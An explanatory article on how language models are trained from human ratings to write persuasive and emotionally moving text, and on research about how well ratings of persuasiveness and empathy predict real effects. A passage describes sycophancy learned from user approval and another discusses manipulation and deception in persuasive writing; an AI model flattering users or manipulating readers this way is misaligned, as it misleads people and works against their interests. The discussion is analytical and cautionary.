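# Training language models to persuade people and move their emotions, and what human ratings contribute

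## How a language model learns from human judgements of its writing

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Developers can train a model to write for an effect on the reader, such as an argument that changes someone's opinion or a story that leaves them sad. To do so, they need to know which texts have that effect, and they usually find out by having people read and judge them. Developers can use several methods to adjust the model based on those judgements.

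Suppose a charity that pays for cataract operations wants a letter asking for donations, and a language model has written two drafts. Draft A tells the story of a grandmother who sees her grandson's face for the first time after surgery. Draft B gives the price of an operation, the number of operations the charity paid for last year and the share of each donation that goes to administration. The charity can send only one draft. It also wants a model that writes more letters like the better one, but it hasn't yet decided what makes a letter better.

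### From predicting text to writing on request

Training begins with pretraining. Developers take an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it assigns a high probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that the training text includes plenty of writing meant to persuade, so the model has some rhetorical skill before anyone rewards it. But a base model is poor at following requests. Given the prompt "Write a fundraising letter for an eye charity", it may well continue with three more writing assignments, because such lines often appear in lists on the web.

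Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model further to imitate chosen example texts, each of which pairs a request (the prompt) with a good response. The charity could use its old letters, each paired with a one-line description of its purpose. The model still learns by predicting the next fragment, but every example now has the form the developer wants.

Imitation is limited because an example shows the model one acceptable letter but not which letters are worse. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the later stages of training work on whole responses and add the missing information about which response is better and which kinds to avoid.

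### Two drafts and one number

Developers need human judgements in the form of comparisons. They show a person, usually a contractor called a rater or labeller, one prompt with two or more responses and ask which response is best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early on, found that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions with them, and asked people to choose among four texts instead. Some comparison forms also record how much better one response is, from "A is slightly better" to "A is much better", though developers often keep only the winner.

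The wording of the question determines what the rater judges. Given the same two letters, a rater may choose one when asked "Which letter is more convincing?" and the other when asked "Which letter moved you more?" Every later training step is the same for both questions.

No charity can put each future draft before a panel, so developers train a second model to predict the panel's verdict. This is the reward model. They usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. The standard way to train it, which both Lambert and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) set out, uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons:

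P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards of drafts A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher than B's, and to 88% if it is two points higher.

Training estimates the unknown rewards from the raters' known choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives those choices a high probability, and the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If draft A's reward is one point higher than draft B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, so a choice with a low predicted probability changes the parameters more. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the average penalty is lowest when A's reward is about one point higher.

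The formula uses only the difference between the two drafts' rewards, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a reward has no meaning by itself. Raters would probably prefer a high-scoring letter to the alternatives, but it may be that neither of the charity's drafts would bring in a donation. The formula also doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong disagreement. If raters split 73 to 27, all hundred may have found the drafts nearly equal, or the grandmother's story may have put 27 of them off entirely. The reward is the same in both cases, although the difference matters to a charity that wants to keep the people on its mailing list.

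The choice of raters also matters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the field its standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, and they state that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves. The people paid to rate the charity's drafts are probably not the people who receive its letters. Having the same raters grade the finished model does not solve this. Ziegler and colleagues warn that high marks from those raters show only that training has fitted their judgements, not whether those judgements capture what the developer cares about.

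### Putting the score to use

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several letters for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring letters more likely. The cycle then repeats with new letters. In the basic version, no person reads any of these letters, although developers can pause training to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

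Without a restraint, this process drifts towards whatever text scores highest, including text quite unlike anything the raters judged, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the algorithm maximises, on average over the letters the model writes,

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

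where r is the letter's reward, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write this letter, and p_start is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Averaged over letters, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer sets β. A large value holds the model close to where it began, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue reward.

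The choice of β has a large effect on the trained model. Lambert derives the exact solution, in which the ideal trained model gives each text its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the charity's drafts, and draft A scores one point more. With β at 1, the trained model favours A by 2.7 to 1, which matches the raters' split of 73 to 27. With β at 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to 1. Real training only approximates the ideal, but the model can still end up following a preference nearly every time, even though more than a quarter of the raters did not share it. If the majority liked draft A for its smooth prose, training makes the model write smooth prose more often.

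Preference optimisation pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. The best-known form, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with β × log(p_new / p_start), so a text has a high reward if the model has become more likely to write it than it was at the start. Training widens the gap in reward between the better text and the worse one, though the probability of both often falls, with the worse one falling further. The method needs less computing power than reinforcement learning and is simpler to run, but Lambert reports that it tends to do slightly worse in comparisons. One likely reason is that it usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new texts to score.

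In best-of-k selection, the language model generates k candidate replies and the system sends the one that the reward model scores highest. If k is 20, the charity pays for twenty drafts for each one it sends. This process doesn't change the language model, but developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning drafts, a technique they call rejection sampling, which should make it produce such drafts more often on the first attempt.

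Commercial developers now run many rounds of training and mix these methods. They also increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A fundraising letter has no correct answer to check against, so anyone who wants persuasive text must choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for persuasiveness.

### Five signals to train on

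The methods above need only a score, or a mark that says which of two texts did better. A rater's opinion can supply it, and so can a bank transfer. The charity could train on any of these:

| Signal | Who supplies it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness: "How convincing is this letter?" | Hired raters, or a sample of likely donors | Straight after reading, often with a rival draft alongside | Whether the rater's own view or conduct changed |
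| Rated emotional impact: "How moving is this letter?" | Hired raters, or a sample of likely donors | Straight after reading | Whether the rater felt the emotion or only recognised it, unless the question says which; how long it lasted; what it led to |
| Reported change of belief: "How worthwhile are these operations?" | Readers who answer before and after the letter, or readers and a control group | Minutes apart, sometimes with a follow-up weeks later | Whether the reader acts on the belief; whether the letter's claims are true |
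| Behaviour, such as a donation | Recipients of the real letter | Days or weeks after it arrives | Why they gave; whether they would endorse the decision later; any change of mind in people who could not afford to give |
| Approval or continued use: a thumbs-up, a return visit | Users of the writing tool or chatbot | During use and over the following months | Whether the text was accurate; whether it affected any other reader; whether the use is good for the user |

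Perceived persuasiveness, which communication researchers call perceived message effectiveness, is how convincing or effective people say a message is. Actual persuasion is the change in belief, attitude or behaviour that the message causes, measured against a control group. Expressed emotion is the emotion a reader attributes to a text or its author, and felt emotion is the emotion the reader has while reading or afterwards.

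In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) treat ratings of a message as proxies for persuasion, since a reader can rate a charity's letter as very persuasive and keep the same opinion. They count changes in belief, attitude and behaviour as direct outcomes. Even these can be unreliable, because a reader who guesses what the charity hopes to hear may report a change that did not happen, and a stated intention to give is weaker evidence than a gift.

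If the charity posts draft A to one random part of its list and draft B to another, it learns which letter brings in more money. Some supporters give every December regardless, so the charity also needs a control group to learn whether either letter increases donations at all. It can create one by sending no letter to a third random part of the list, then comparing what each group gives.

Cost favors the opposite choice. If 2% of recipients donate, a thousand letters yield twenty gifts over several weeks, while a paid rater can compare dozens of drafts in an afternoon. Clicks and expressions of agreement in a conversation come even faster, and Jones and Bergen suggest that developers could use them to improve a model's persuasiveness quickly. The cheapest source of training feedback is a simulated audience, a language model that plays the reader or listener. It can replace people in every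 row of the table, assuming it responds to a letter as they would.

Approval comes from a different source than the other signals. The charity's fundraiser approves a draft before the donor reads it. With a chatbot, the person who approves the text is also the person it may influence, and people tend to approve of agreement and praise. A model that learns from their approval can become sycophantic, which means it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

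### Persuasion and manipulation

A score records that a letter worked but not how, so it doesn't show whether the letter manipulated its reader. Manipulation here means influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Jones and Bergen add that it is covert. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies openly on reason and evidence, and they treat deception as the kind of manipulation that causes false beliefs.

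The boundary is disputed, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line, giving the selective use of facts as an example. If the grandmother in Draft A does not exist, the letter deceives its readers. If she exists and the letter describes a typical operation, her story is a true reason to give, and sympathy for her is part of understanding that reason. But if she is real and every sentence about her is accurate, yet the charity picked her because her sight recovered far better than most patients' does, some people would call the letter manipulative and others would call it ordinary fundraising.

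## What a rating of persuasiveness measures

Public health agencies faced the same problem as the charity before language models existed. An agency might have forty drafts of an anti-smoking advertisement and enough money to broadcast three. It could run a small trial of each draft and count how many smokers quit, but the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, describes such trials as slow, expensive and highly impractical. Agencies usually show the drafts to some of the people they hope to reach instead, and ask how effective each one seems.

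Ratings of persuasiveness measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people think a message is. Communication researchers have debated for nearly twenty years how well this predicts actual persuasion. The debate also applies to language models, because a reward model trained on these ratings learns to reproduce them.

### The questions on the form

Researchers measure persuasiveness with many different questions, some about the text itself. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether an advertisement grabbed their attention, gave useful information and was convincing. On the same form, they rated the advertisement's effect on them: whether it made vaping seem a good or a bad idea, and whether it discouraged or encouraged them. Researchers call ratings of the text itself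 "message perceptions" and ratings of its likely impact "effects perceptions".

Some researchers ask raters to predict a message's effect on other people. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, an experiment on messages about physical activity, asked participants whether the material was convincing, whether inactive people of their age would become more active after reading it, and whether it would help to convince their friends and family. The researchers added the answers into one score from 0 to 9. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a study of advice on vaccinating children against COVID-19, also used a single score for how persuasive the advice would be to the participants themselves and to other parents.

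A rater may well give each of these questions a different answer. Someone who already gives to the eye charity every month might find draft A convincing, report truthfully that it changed nothing for her, and guess that it would work on her brother. She's a reasonable judge of the first two, but the third is a forecast about another person. A total score doesn't show which of the three answers raised it.

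Raters also choose whom to think about. In a study of 155 students and 100 members of the public, *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard and Ye, 2008) found that most had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message. Whom they had in mind varied by message and by rater, and the more people or groups a rater had in mind, the higher the rating. Two raters can therefore score the same letter differently if they imagine different recipients. Raters are free to make this choice when the only question on the form is "Which letter is more convincing?"

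Dillard and Ye also found that judgements of a message's overall impact and of its particular qualities formed two separate dimensions, although these were close enough that a single score might serve for both. *Can I Influence You?* developed another scale and found three dimensions: effectiveness, quality and capability. The number of dimensions in a persuasiveness rating therefore depends on the questionnaire.

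### Do people who rate a message highly change their minds?

The best-known evidence in favour of ratings is a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They pointed out that campaign researchers had assumed the ratings were valid without demonstrating it. Across 40 cases, the correlation between perceived effectiveness and attitude was .41, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

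The figure of .41 includes a correction for attenuation. Random error in the questionnaires used to measure ratings and attitudes makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one, and the correction estimates the correlation without that error. If both questionnaires had a reliability of .8, for example, an observed correlation of .33 would become .41. Even after correction, ratings and attitudes share only about 17% of their variation (.41 squared). The strength of the link also seemed to vary with the kind of study, but Dillard and colleagues could not establish how, because the pattern changed with the method of analysis. They still concluded that the ratings had proved useful for developing campaigns.

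A correlation between how effective people judge a message to be and how much it persuades them doesn't show which causes the other. A reader might be persuaded because she judges the message effective, or judge it effective because she notices that she has changed her mind. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, compared these explanations in five studies. Two used questionnaires about frightening health messages, with 202 and 204 participants. Two more, with 140 and 237 participants, used a total of 13 public service announcements. The last was an experiment with 119 people and two announcements. The results of all five favoured the first explanation, that judging a message effective leads to persuasion.

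The researchers used structural equation analysis on the questionnaire data. They wrote each causal account as a set of equations and checked which set fitted the observed correlations better. This method can show that one account fits better than another, but it can't rule out a cause that neither includes. For example, a smoker who already wants to quit may, for that reason alone, both praise an advertisement and express anti-smoking attitudes.

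A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that the messages themselves had an effect. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) followed 1,514 American adolescents for three weeks. They randomly assigned each adolescent to watch either control videos or vaping prevention advertisements from The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign. The adolescents watched three videos at each of the first three visits and answered questions about their susceptibility to vaping at all four.

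By the fourth visit, the adolescents who had watched the campaign's advertisements were less susceptible to vaping than the control group. They had also rated their videos higher at the first visit, and those first ratings predicted susceptibility at all four visits. Ma and colleagues report that effects perceptions, meaning whether participants thought the videos would affect them, "fully mediated" the advertisements' impact. Once the researchers accounted for these perceptions, they found no separate effect of watching the campaign.

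The trial shows that the advertisements worked and that ratings can distinguish them from the control videos. It is weaker evidence that high ratings cause persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the ratings. The measures also overlap, since an adolescent who reports that an advertisement discourages her from vaping has nearly reported that she is less likely to vape. Finally, the trial compared a group of prevention advertisements with control videos, but an agency choosing among forty drafts needs to know which advertisement works best.

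### Better readers or better messages

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, argues that much of the evidence for ratings doesn't test whether the message with the higher average rating persuades more, which is what an agency wants to know. This evidence is a positive correlation across people, meaning that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the view it advocates or adopt the behaviour it recommends. O'Keefe's point is that such a correlation does not mathematically imply that higher-rated messages persuade more, even if every reader answers honestly and every questionnaire works perfectly.

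Suppose four readers see message A and four others see message B. Each reader rates the message, and the researchers measure how many points that reader's opinion shifts towards the message's position.

| Message | Readers' ratings | Average rating | Readers' shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |

Among the readers of each message, those who give higher ratings also shift more, without exception. Across all eight readers the correlation is .67, well above the figure in the meta-analysis. Yet message B has the higher average rating although message A is more persuasive, so an agency that relied on the ratings would broadcast B.

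The correlation is positive because the readers differ from one another much more than the messages do. To calculate it, we multiply each reader's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average shift, then add up the products. The total is 8, with +10 from differences among readers of the same message and −2 from the difference between the messages. Dividing 8 by 12, which is the total squared distance for the ratings and also for the shifts, gives .67.

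O'Keefe makes the same point with two invented data sets, both with a correlation of .94. In one, the group with the higher average on the first measure also has the higher average on the second. In the other, that group has the lower average on the second. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the two measures put the groups in the same order.

This matters for training because a reward model compares texts, not readers. When each rater compares both drafts, a tendency to rate everything generously cancels out. But even if every rater preferred the same draft, the other could still change more minds.

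O'Keefe suggests that ratings partly measure readiness to change, which could explain why they predict what people do even if they don't identify the better message. For example, a smoker who has already set a date to quit finds the arguments in an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds them stupid. Six months later the first smoker has quit and the second hasn't, so their ratings predicted the outcome even if the advertisement influenced neither of them.

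O'Keefe cites many studies in which ratings differ according to what people thought or did before they saw the message. For instance, people who had received the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine rated messages promoting it more favourably than people who had not, and several studies found that non-smokers rated anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers did. In these examples the behaviour came before the messages, so the messages can't have caused it.

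One trial of vaping messages produced the pattern his explanation predicts. In *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms*, researchers randomly assigned 569 young adults to see eight messages about either vaping or sun safety. Participants responded favourably to the vaping messages, but the researchers found no effect on beliefs about vaping, its perceived harms or behaviour in the full sample. Among those who saw the vaping messages, though, a month later the people who had rated them as more effective were less likely to intend to try cigarettes. This last result is from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

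### How often the higher-rated message wins

O'Keefe asks for evidence that compares messages, and in a 2018 review he collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which he reported was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank on ratings and their rank on persuasion was −.053, or practically zero. If those figures hold for fundraising letters, a charity that asked raters to choose between two drafts a hundred times would get the better draft about 58 times, compared with about 50 if it tossed a coin.

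In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a paper from the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in two pretests rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups. All four made people more willing to follow public health guidance than seeing no message did. But across three studies, none of them consistently did better than a standard public health message, so the differences in the pretest ratings did not reliably show up in the experiments.

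Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied in the same journal that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* sets out a protocol for testing messages with ratings of effectiveness and argument strength, and reviews the evidence for both. The case for efficiency is strong, since a cheap but somewhat inaccurate measure may be more useful to a small agency than an accurate one it can't afford.

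A reliable measure gives consistent results, but it can be consistently wrong about which message works, so the dispute is about validity. Defenders of ratings often cite long-term studies, such as six on tobacco education that Noar, Barker and colleagues reviewed. On average, people's ratings correlated at .26 with their later intentions to quit and at .20 with their later quitting behaviour. Ratings therefore predict later intentions and behaviour to some extent. But these are again correlations across people, so they do not answer O'Keefe's objection.

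O'Keefe's own count also has a weakness, because the experiments that decide which message is "more effective" have random error. Suppose draft A truly shifts opinion by two points more than draft B, and an experiment estimates the difference with a standard error of four points. The experiment will put the drafts in the right order only about 69% of the time, so even a rater who always knew the truth would agree with the experiments in only about 69% of such pairs. This error pushes any measure's success rate towards 50%, so the ratings in O'Keefe's review may have been more accurate than 58% suggests, though how much more is unknown. Ratings may also predict effectiveness well when messages differ greatly, as the campaign advertisements and control videos did in the vaping trial, and poorly when a developer compares two competent drafts on the same subject. Training a language model on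 its own output mostly involves the second kind of comparison, and strong selection on an imperfect rating can amplify the rating's errors.

An agency that distrusts ratings can measure changes in attitudes instead of waiting to see whether people quit smoking. O'Keefe's later *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If one version changes attitudes more than another, it will probably change behaviour more too. Measuring attitudes still requires an experiment with separate groups of readers, but it takes minutes rather than months. Developers can also train language models on changes in belief measured this way.

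### What professionals can predict

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who write persuasive messages for a living judge them better than ordinary raters do. They used 172 messages on 21 political issues, taken from real campaign material such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message, from the pro-legalisation Marijuana Policy Project, cited a poll in which 66% of adults supported legal cannabis use.

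Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment that measured how messages affected people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to see messages on three issues or to join a control group that saw none, then asked everyone for their opinions, which gave 67,215 observations. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict the messages' effects. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

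Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners seemed to have an advantage, but once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how far messages move people in general, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better, and neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. This tendency makes predictions less accurate but no less useful for choosing a message. Suppose two letters shift opinion by 1 point and 3 points. A member of the public who predicts 11 and 13 is far off on both but picks the right letter, while a consultant who predicts 3 and 1 is closer on both but picks the wrong one.

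Other forecasting studies have had mixed results. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no more accurate, and often less accurate, than simple rules such as assuming that an intervention has no effect. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. Forecasts were correlated with results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects.

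Expertise may also help with only part of the task. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* found that practitioners were better at predicting which interventions would do best, and academics were better at predicting which would do worst. A developer might therefore find it useful to ask experts to discard weak texts. The evidence for letting them choose the single most persuasive political message is poor, and the most direct test of this is Broockman and colleagues' study of 172 messages.

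Professional campaigns can also run their own experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of 146 such experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. Kalla recommends running experiments to practitioners who now rely on intuition.

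### GPT-3 and the vaccination messages

Early studies of persuasive text written by language models often took their measures from health communication. An influential example is *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to write messages encouraging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. GPT-3 is now far behind current models, so the study is mainly of interest for how it measured persuasion.

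The model had been trained on text written before the pandemic, and some of its messages promoted flu vaccines or described products that didn't exist. When the prompt included two examples of good messages, 16 of 52 outputs were accurate, relevant, persuasive in intent and usable without editing. 4 of 30 outputs met these criteria with plain instructions, and 2 of 10 did with a version of the model designed to follow instructions. The researchers selected ten of the usable messages to represent the model's best work and compared them with ten from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

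In the main comparison, 852 people recruited online each read one message without knowing who had written it. They rated its effectiveness on four items, including whether it had made them stop and think, and rated the strength of its argument on nine items. They also reported their attitude to vaccination. GPT-3's messages scored higher than the CDC's on all three measures, though Karinshak and colleagues had expected the opposite.

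The ratings varied much more with the reader than with whether the CDC or GPT-3 wrote the message. On the five-point effectiveness scale, vaccinated readers gave the CDC's messages an average of 3.73 and GPT-3's 3.77, while unvaccinated readers gave them 2.73 and 2.98. Vaccinated readers therefore rated the CDC's messages about a point higher than unvaccinated readers did, but neither group rated GPT-3's messages more than a quarter of a point above the CDC's. This is the pattern O'Keefe describes, since people had decided whether to get vaccinated before they took part.

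The attitude results are stronger evidence of persuasion than the ratings. Karinshak and colleagues assigned the messages at random, so a difference in attitude between the groups afterwards can be an effect of what they read. Unvaccinated readers averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message on a nine-point scale between opposites such as "harmful" and "beneficial". But every group read a message, so we can't tell whether the GPT-3 messages improved attitudes or the CDC messages made them worse. The result also doesn't establish that GPT-3 generally writes better vaccination messages than the CDC, because there were only ten texts from each source and GPT-3's ten were chosen for quality.

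Later studies continued to use ratings. Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, tested messages written with help from ChatGPT by asking people which of two was more persuasive. Beckmann, Link and Bachl, in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, asked Germans to judge the strength of arguments by ChatGPT and by medical experts. Such designs show which text an audience prefers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people who view a message positively are often more persuaded by it, but making them view it more positively doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. The paper concludes that earlier work of this kind had not conclusively shown that model-written messages persuade, and it measures attitudes instead.

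Labeling a message as AI-written can lower its rating even when the text stays the same. In a further experiment with 1,496 people, Karinshak and colleagues presented the same twenty messages, with minor edits, as the work of the CDC, a doctor or an AI, or with no source. The labels were often false, so some people read a CDC message labeled as AI-written. GPT-3's messages averaged 3.93 for argument strength and 3.61 for effectiveness without a label, and 3.60 and 3.28 with an AI label.

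The arguments in the labelled messages were no weaker, so the ratings must have reflected something besides the arguments. Karinshak and colleagues point to trust, since participants trusted doctors (3.98 out of 5) and the CDC (3.77) more than AI (3.10). But trust can't be the whole explanation, because the AI label made almost no difference to ratings of messages that the CDC had actually written. Those messages averaged 3.60 for argument strength without a label and 3.63 with the AI label.

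The label's effect on attitudes was less clear. Readers of GPT-3's messages reported somewhat less favourable attitudes to vaccination when they saw the AI label, 2.38 against 2.80, but answers varied widely and the researchers found attitudes similar across all conditions. In a larger experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not reduce the effect.

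The two studies used different topics and models, so they don't prove that a label lowers ratings without making the text less persuasive. They still give developers a reason to control what raters know about a text's author. If both drafts in a comparison carry an AI label that lowers their ratings equally, the effect cancels out. But if a rater prefers a human fundraiser's letter to a labelled draft because of the label, the reward model may learn to score the human's style more highly.

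## What a rating of emotional impact measures

Raters who are asked "How moving is this letter?" have to decide whose feelings to report. One gives draft A a high mark because the grandmother is clearly overjoyed to see her grandson. Another does so because he thinks most people would find the scene touching, although he feels nothing himself after reading nine similar letters that day. A third, whose own mother went blind, does so because the letter brought her to tears. A reward model trained on those marks cannot tell the three reasons apart.

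### Three questions a rater may answer

Developers can avoid this confusion by asking about one thing at a time. "What emotion does this letter express?" is about the text, and a rater can point to the sentences that support her answer. "How would a typical reader feel?" requires a prediction about other people, which developers can check by asking a sample of readers what they felt. "How did you feel while you read it?" is about felt emotion, and only the rater can answer it.

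The emotion a text expresses can differ from the emotion its readers feel, in kind as well as in strength. A letter from a patient who has waited four years for surgery may express anger, while most readers would probably feel pity and the manager of the hospital might feel guilty. A model that learns to maximise expressed anger will write angrier letters, and past some point those letters may leave readers feeling less sorry for the patient. A model can also easily inflate expressed emotion by having its characters announce their feelings, because readers recognise grief when a character declares it, whether or not they share it.

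People get a lot of everyday practice guessing how others will feel, so their forecasts of emotion may be more accurate than the forecasts of political persuasion that Broockman and colleagues collected. But a rater asked to imagine a typical reader still has to decide who that reader is, as raters of persuasiveness do.

### The rater and the person addressed

A reply to someone in distress, unlike a fundraising letter sent to thousands of strangers, is meant for one person, who knows things that an outside rater doesn't. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has stopped speaking to her, and the reply suggests that she send her sister a letter. The rater finds the suggestion kind and sensible because he doesn't know that the woman has already sent two letters.

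In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants received a reply from a person or an AI system and reported how heard and understood it made them feel. They generally judged the AI's replies more supportive and responsive. In a follow-up study, outside raters judged that the AI was more disciplined than people in offering emotional support and holding back practical suggestions. The recipients and the outside raters therefore agreed about which source did better overall. However, a developer who uses outside raters to choose between two drafts by the same model needs stronger evidence, that the raters agree with recipients about individual replies.

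A reader's own history can also change how strongly a text affects her. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* asked participants how much empathy they felt towards stories by people and by ChatGPT. When both kinds came from existing collections, the human stories averaged 4.01 and ChatGPT's 3.83. When ChatGPT instead wrote a new story based on one the participant had told, its stories averaged 4.30, against 3.96 for human stories from the collection. A rater who had not told the original story would presumably miss some of what made the new one moving.

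Even the person addressed can only report what she notices and is willing to admit. Self-report is still the best way to learn which emotion someone felt and what it was about, but a participant may report the feeling she thinks the text deserves. Researchers can reduce one source of confusion by asking separately about the reply and about the reader's own feelings. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, for example, measured both how much empathy participants saw in a reply and the positive emotions, negative emotions and support they felt after reading it.

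A report taken a day or a week later helps show how long the effect lasts. The woman may feel comforted for ten minutes, then worse once she realises that the reply told her nothing new. But memory is unreliable and much else happens in a week, so the delayed answers need a control group.

Bodily measures such as heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) track a reader's reaction from moment to moment without interrupting her with questions. They're also harder to adjust out of politeness. But a fast heartbeat can accompany fear, excitement or caffeine, so these measures are better at showing how strongly someone is reacting than which emotion she feels. Brain imaging gives more detail but costs much more. In a 2015 experiment, Lehne and colleagues found that a suspenseful story activated brain areas involved in prediction and in thinking about other people. Developers are unlikely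 to scan thousands of raters, so the usual training signal is a quick verbal judgement by someone the text does not address.

### A template for empathy

Outside raters consistently prefer the empathy in model-written replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. The paper then looks for an explanation in the wording of the replies.

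They took 101 Reddit posts in which people sought support about romance, family and friends, work or school, travel, or mental health. They used a freelancing site to hire writers with degrees in psychology or a related field, 27 of whom supplied 290 usable replies. They asked the writers to reply as a close friend would and to give the best empathic response they could. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts in the role of a peer supporter.

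Another 500 people each read four to eight replies alongside the original posts and rated the replies' empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, Llama's 4.14, GPT-4 Turbo's 4.18 and Qwen's 4.20. Length can't explain the gap, since the human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and well above Llama's 147.

Gueorguieva and colleagues divided the replies into ten "tactics", such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person wrote or offering advice, and recorded the order in which the tactics appeared. The models' replies followed a template. A reply may open with a short expression of sympathy. It then alternates between restating the person's situation and validating their feelings, gives advice and information tied to the situation, adds some reassurance or encouragement, and returns to advice. For example,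 GPT-4 Turbo answered someone who flew into rages over a video game by saying it was really sorry, describing the rage back to them and calling their passion understandable. It then gave six numbered strategies, from time limits to professional help, and assured them that they were not alone.

The template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and covered 85% to 92% of the content in those replies. It matched 40% of the hired writers' replies. Because the researchers had developed the template on these texts, they tested it again on 1,000 posts with three newer models. This time it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies, but only 6% of the popular Reddit comments used as the human comparison. In 68% of those comments, the commenter disclosed a personal experience, such as having been through the same thing. The models never did this in the first study.

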